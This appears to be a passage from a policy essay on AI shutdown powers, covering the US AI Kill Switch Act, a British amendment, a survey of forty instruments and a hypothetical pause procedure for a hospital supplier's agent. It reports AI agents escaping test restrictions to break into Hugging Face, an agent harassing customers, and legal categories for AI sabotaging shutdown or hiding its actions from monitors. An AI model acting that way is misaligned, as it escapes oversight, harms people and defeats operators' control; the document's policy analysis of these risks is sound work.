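The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to keep an off switch and would let the government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

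Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The large providers already have most of these abilities, so the government's new power matters more. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

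- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

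The last category has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would cover the agent described earlier that was told to reduce cancellations and began to harass customers. The bill is less clear about deliberate misuse, such as the spies' use of Claude Code, because the spies intended what it did but its developer, Anthropic, did not.

The Secretary could also name individual accounts for suspension after an incident. The grounds include a risk that the user will break the company's terms of service, which is surprisingly broad for a government order because those terms cover matters such as resale and competing products. The proportionality requirement would limit this ground only if someone challenged the order.

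Users would have little chance to challenge an order. The company would have to tell them, where practicable, that an order exists and how it might affect them, but not the reasons for it. Only the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider. It would have 48 hours to file a petition, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. If the Secretary didn't respond in that time, the petition would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

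The Secretary could impose a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but would first have to offer the company a hearing. The bill provides no compensation for anyone harmed by a mistaken order. As with the June directive, the company would have more reason to obey than to appeal on its customers' behalf.

Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system already in operation. He objects that it applies only after an incident, when the greatest need may be to prevent one. It also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. The bill would leave existing powers in place. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have counted as a covered incident, but the government could still have used export controls.

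Congress is also considering broader proposals, none of which has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

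### Would the attack on Hugging Face count?

Under the bill, nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as a loss-of-control scenario. That seems to exclude the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. The attack otherwise looks like a loss-of-control scenario, since the agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended and got around the restrictions meant to contain them.

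A government lawyer could point to the definition of red-teaming, which requires a "controlled environment". Once the agents reached the internet, their environment was no longer controlled, so the attack arguably took place outside the test. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no definition and no such requirement. It could add that the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others, which might exclude a model still in internal testing.

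The government has the better argument about the purpose of the exclusion, which is presumably to let companies test dangerous behaviour without reporting every result. OpenAI has a respectable argument about the exclusion's wording. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

Even if the incident counted, the emergency power would have come too late, because the break-in ended before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The Secretary could not order a halt to an attack that nobody had recognised, and a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A duty to investigate and pause after an alarm like the one on June 27 would have helped more.

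Blycha and colleagues report that on November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Such a lawsuit could punish careless testing, but it would not stop an agent during an attack.

### Britain's proposed shutdown power

In Britain, the proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential computer systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward the first version, NC12, with support from eleven other MPs, including Conservatives. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

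Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) and would put duties on AI providers as well as data centres.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Lords amendment |
|---|---|---|
| When the power applies | After a covered incident | When ministers reasonably believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
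| Explanation to the legislature | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament with reasons within seven days |
| Who can use the appeal it provides | The AI company | The data centre operator or AI provider |
| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it |
| Conditions for resuming | None | An incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

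The British version is better in that it would allow action on a risk before the worst harm occurred, require regular emergency exercises, and make companies fix the problem before restarting. Users could at least read the reasons in the report to Parliament.

But its appeal provision is poorly drafted. Sobel's text requires written notice and grants a right to go to the High Court when ministers use their enforcement powers, such as closing premises over a suspected offence, but it does not clearly extend these rights to the original shutdown order. The Lords version renumbered the paragraphs without updating the provision's cross-reference, which now points to the paragraph on criminal sentences. A company, and perhaps a user, could still ask for judicial review under general law.

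The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified. The amendment has no exception for testing, but it applies only when a kind of system that British rules protect has been compromised and there is a risk of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the theft of four code repositories posed such a risk. The test would also have had to involve a data centre or provider that ministers had power over.

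The government opposed the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), from Slovenia's Monitor, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the decision and thought a switch held by one country would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of providers and the infrastructure behind them.

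Other critics said a switch would solve only half the problem, because British firms would still depend on foreign technology, ITPro reported. In June the House of Commons had voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring a strategy on that dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

These objections are strong against a switch meant to protect Britain from a model running in the United States. They are weaker when the danger comes from an agent in a British data centre or from a British hospital's use of a model. A local order could end the hospital's use even if the model kept running abroad.

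On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

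The bill was still not law by December 5, 2026. The Commons had considered changes made by the Lords on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the shutdown amendment had passed with it, ministers would have had to write regulations before anyone could use the power.

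### What forty existing instruments provide

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. These are the EU's AI Act, two laws in South Korea, two sets of rules in China, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. He did not count measures against a single user, so the survey provides little information about account bans.

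Of the seven laws, only the EU's Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for halting a running system, and the EU leaves that step to private companies. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. China's rules let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control information.

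Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work, because no agency has the lead and no dedicated organisation supports the agencies. He considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities require a suspension.

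None of the forty specifies the order in which to shut down an agent's parts, or who may authorise restarting it. Perez therefore proposes that lawmakers require every company that controls part of an agent to maintain a way to stop it and to agree in advance on a joint plan. In an emergency, a regulator could give orders to computing companies and model hosts as well as to the company that built the model.

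His limits on those orders are the most useful part for users. Each order would identify the activity to stop, disturb other users as little as possible and give reasons. It would expire after a short time unless the regulator showed again that the order was necessary. It would set the conditions for resuming and name who could certify that the company had met them. Anyone affected could get a prompt review. The June 2026 withdrawal ended roughly this way, but customers did not know in advance what would bring the models back.

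Perez also wants companies to check that a stop order is genuine, because an attacker who could forge one could shut down a hospital's software. In the EU, he would require the regulator to investigate credible evidence from a business that uses a system and to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He proposes this for stopping dangerous systems, but a similar rule could help a business show that its own agent should restart.

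An order to a computing company could stop agents that a model provider cannot. It could also affect many more uninvolved customers, so requiring the order to identify a specific activity would be essential. Perez does not work out how a regulator would promptly hear thousands of affected users.

### A hospital supplier's agent

The following hypothetical example combines these proposals into a procedure for a provider. A company supplies 40 hospitals with dialysis equipment. Its agent runs on the company's own server, checks each hospital's stock using a login supplied by that hospital, and orders deliveries. On a Tuesday morning, the provider's monitor flags the agent for scanning one hospital's network and trying to log in to several machines.

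An attacker may have hijacked the agent, or the hospital may have moved its stock system to a new server and the agent may be looking for it. The provider estimates a 5 percent chance of an intrusion. With the costs used earlier, that easily justifies an hour's pause but is nowhere near enough to justify a ban.

| Time | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Stops answering the agent, but not the company's other agents |
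| 10:05 | Notifies the company |
| 10:20 | Offers limited access to a verified employee |
| 11:00 | Deadline for a first decision by a person |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | Deadline for a full decision with written reasons |
| Friday, 10:00 | Deadline for an outside reviewer's first ruling, if the company appeals |

**The notice** gives the time, the API key involved, a case number and the suspected violation, which is attempted access to another organisation's network. In it, the provider asks whether the hospital authorised the activity and who can confirm this. The provider leaves out the monitor's threshold, the exact actions that triggered it and any links to other accounts. Because someone may have stolen the key, the provider sends the notice to contacts that the company registered earlier. The provider also advises the company to have the hospital disable the agent's login, which the provider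 cannot do itself.

An urgent message about a security problem can look like fraud. Business Quarter cites a survey by Exclaimer, an email company, in which 46 percent of UK adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. An employee should therefore be able to find the same notice by going directly to the provider's website.

**Limited access** lets the company continue its urgent work during the review. The provider issues a new key to a verified employee and refuses any request that includes tools. The employee can use the model to plan deliveries, then place the orders by phone. This is slower, and the company still has to prepare its agent in advance for a sudden stop, but no hospital has to go without supplies.

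The reviewer sees the logs and the company's answer, and calls the hospital on a number from the hospital's own website. If the hospital confirms that it moved the system, the provider restores the agent before 11:00. The provider also states in writing that the company did nothing wrong, credits the lost time, and records the new server so that the same activity does not trigger another alarm.

The hospital may instead say that it changed nothing. Suppose it would say so in 80 percent of real intrusions, but in only 2 percent of innocent cases, when the person who answers does not know about the move. The probability of an intrusion then rises from 5 percent to about 68 percent:

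(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.68

This justifies keeping the agent offline for several days, but not yet banning the company, which may also be a victim. The provider should tell the company that, to resume, it must replace the stolen key, remove whatever misled the agent, and get the hospital to confirm that the intruder's access has been closed off. A named reviewer then checks these steps and restores the agent. A ban would be right if the logs showed that the company's own staff had ordered the break-in.

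If the provider misses a deadline, the agent should not restart automatically, because it may be dangerous. The case should go to a senior manager, and the provider should credit the company for each further hour, so that delay costs the provider something.

**The outside reviewer** examines the logs on the provider's own systems under a duty of confidentiality. By Friday the reviewer can order the provider to widen the limited access, but full access returns only after a complete review. The ruling has to bind the provider, or a company that gets no publicity would be no better off than it is now. Governments or the industry would have to fund and train reviewers with enough technical knowledge.

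Every six months, the provider would publish the number of pauses and bans for each type of violation, the typical time before a person reviewed them, the share reversed, and the results of a random audit. Outsiders could then see whether hospital suppliers or security testers suffered unusually many false alarms.

### Speed, scale, cost and tipping off

The pause takes effect before anyone writes a notice or hears a reply, so a provider can still act quickly against an agent that can do serious damage in minutes. Staff might still hesitate if they feared blame for a false alarm. A provider should therefore accept that most pauses will prove unnecessary, and judge its staff on how quickly they review each pause.

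The number of bans is a more serious problem. No provider could give each of the 11.4 million accounts banned in six months a phone call and a decision within an hour. But a newly registered account that has done no work needs only an automatic notice and an ordinary appeal. Suppose 1 percent of the bans affected established customers with working agents, and each urgent review took 30 minutes. The 114,000 cases would take 57,000 hours, or about 57 full-time staff over the six months, with more needed to cover nights and weekends. Attackers would try to buy or steal established accounts to get the faster review, so those accounts should still be paused as strictly as new ones.

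At $75,000 per person for six months, those 57 staff would cost about $4.3 million. If 10 percent of the cutoffs were mistakes, the reviews would pay for themselves once each correction saved a user about $375. But the provider would be paying for reviews that save its users money. It might still offer them to win customers who need reliable agents, but otherwise a law or contract would have to require them. Small providers could share reviewers or, as under the Digital Services Act, have fewer duties.

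Providers now withhold the reasons for a shutdown in more cases than the risk of tipping off attackers justifies, since naming the suspected violation reveals little once the agent has stopped. Secrecy matters more when a provider is watching one account to find others, or when a criminal investigation is under way. In those cases, a senior reviewer could delay the notice for a few days and would have to justify each extension in writing. The customer would get the reasons when the delay ended.

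This procedure would not help a customer whose provider had acted on a government order. That customer would need a way to challenge the order itself, and neither the American bill nor the British amendment provides one.
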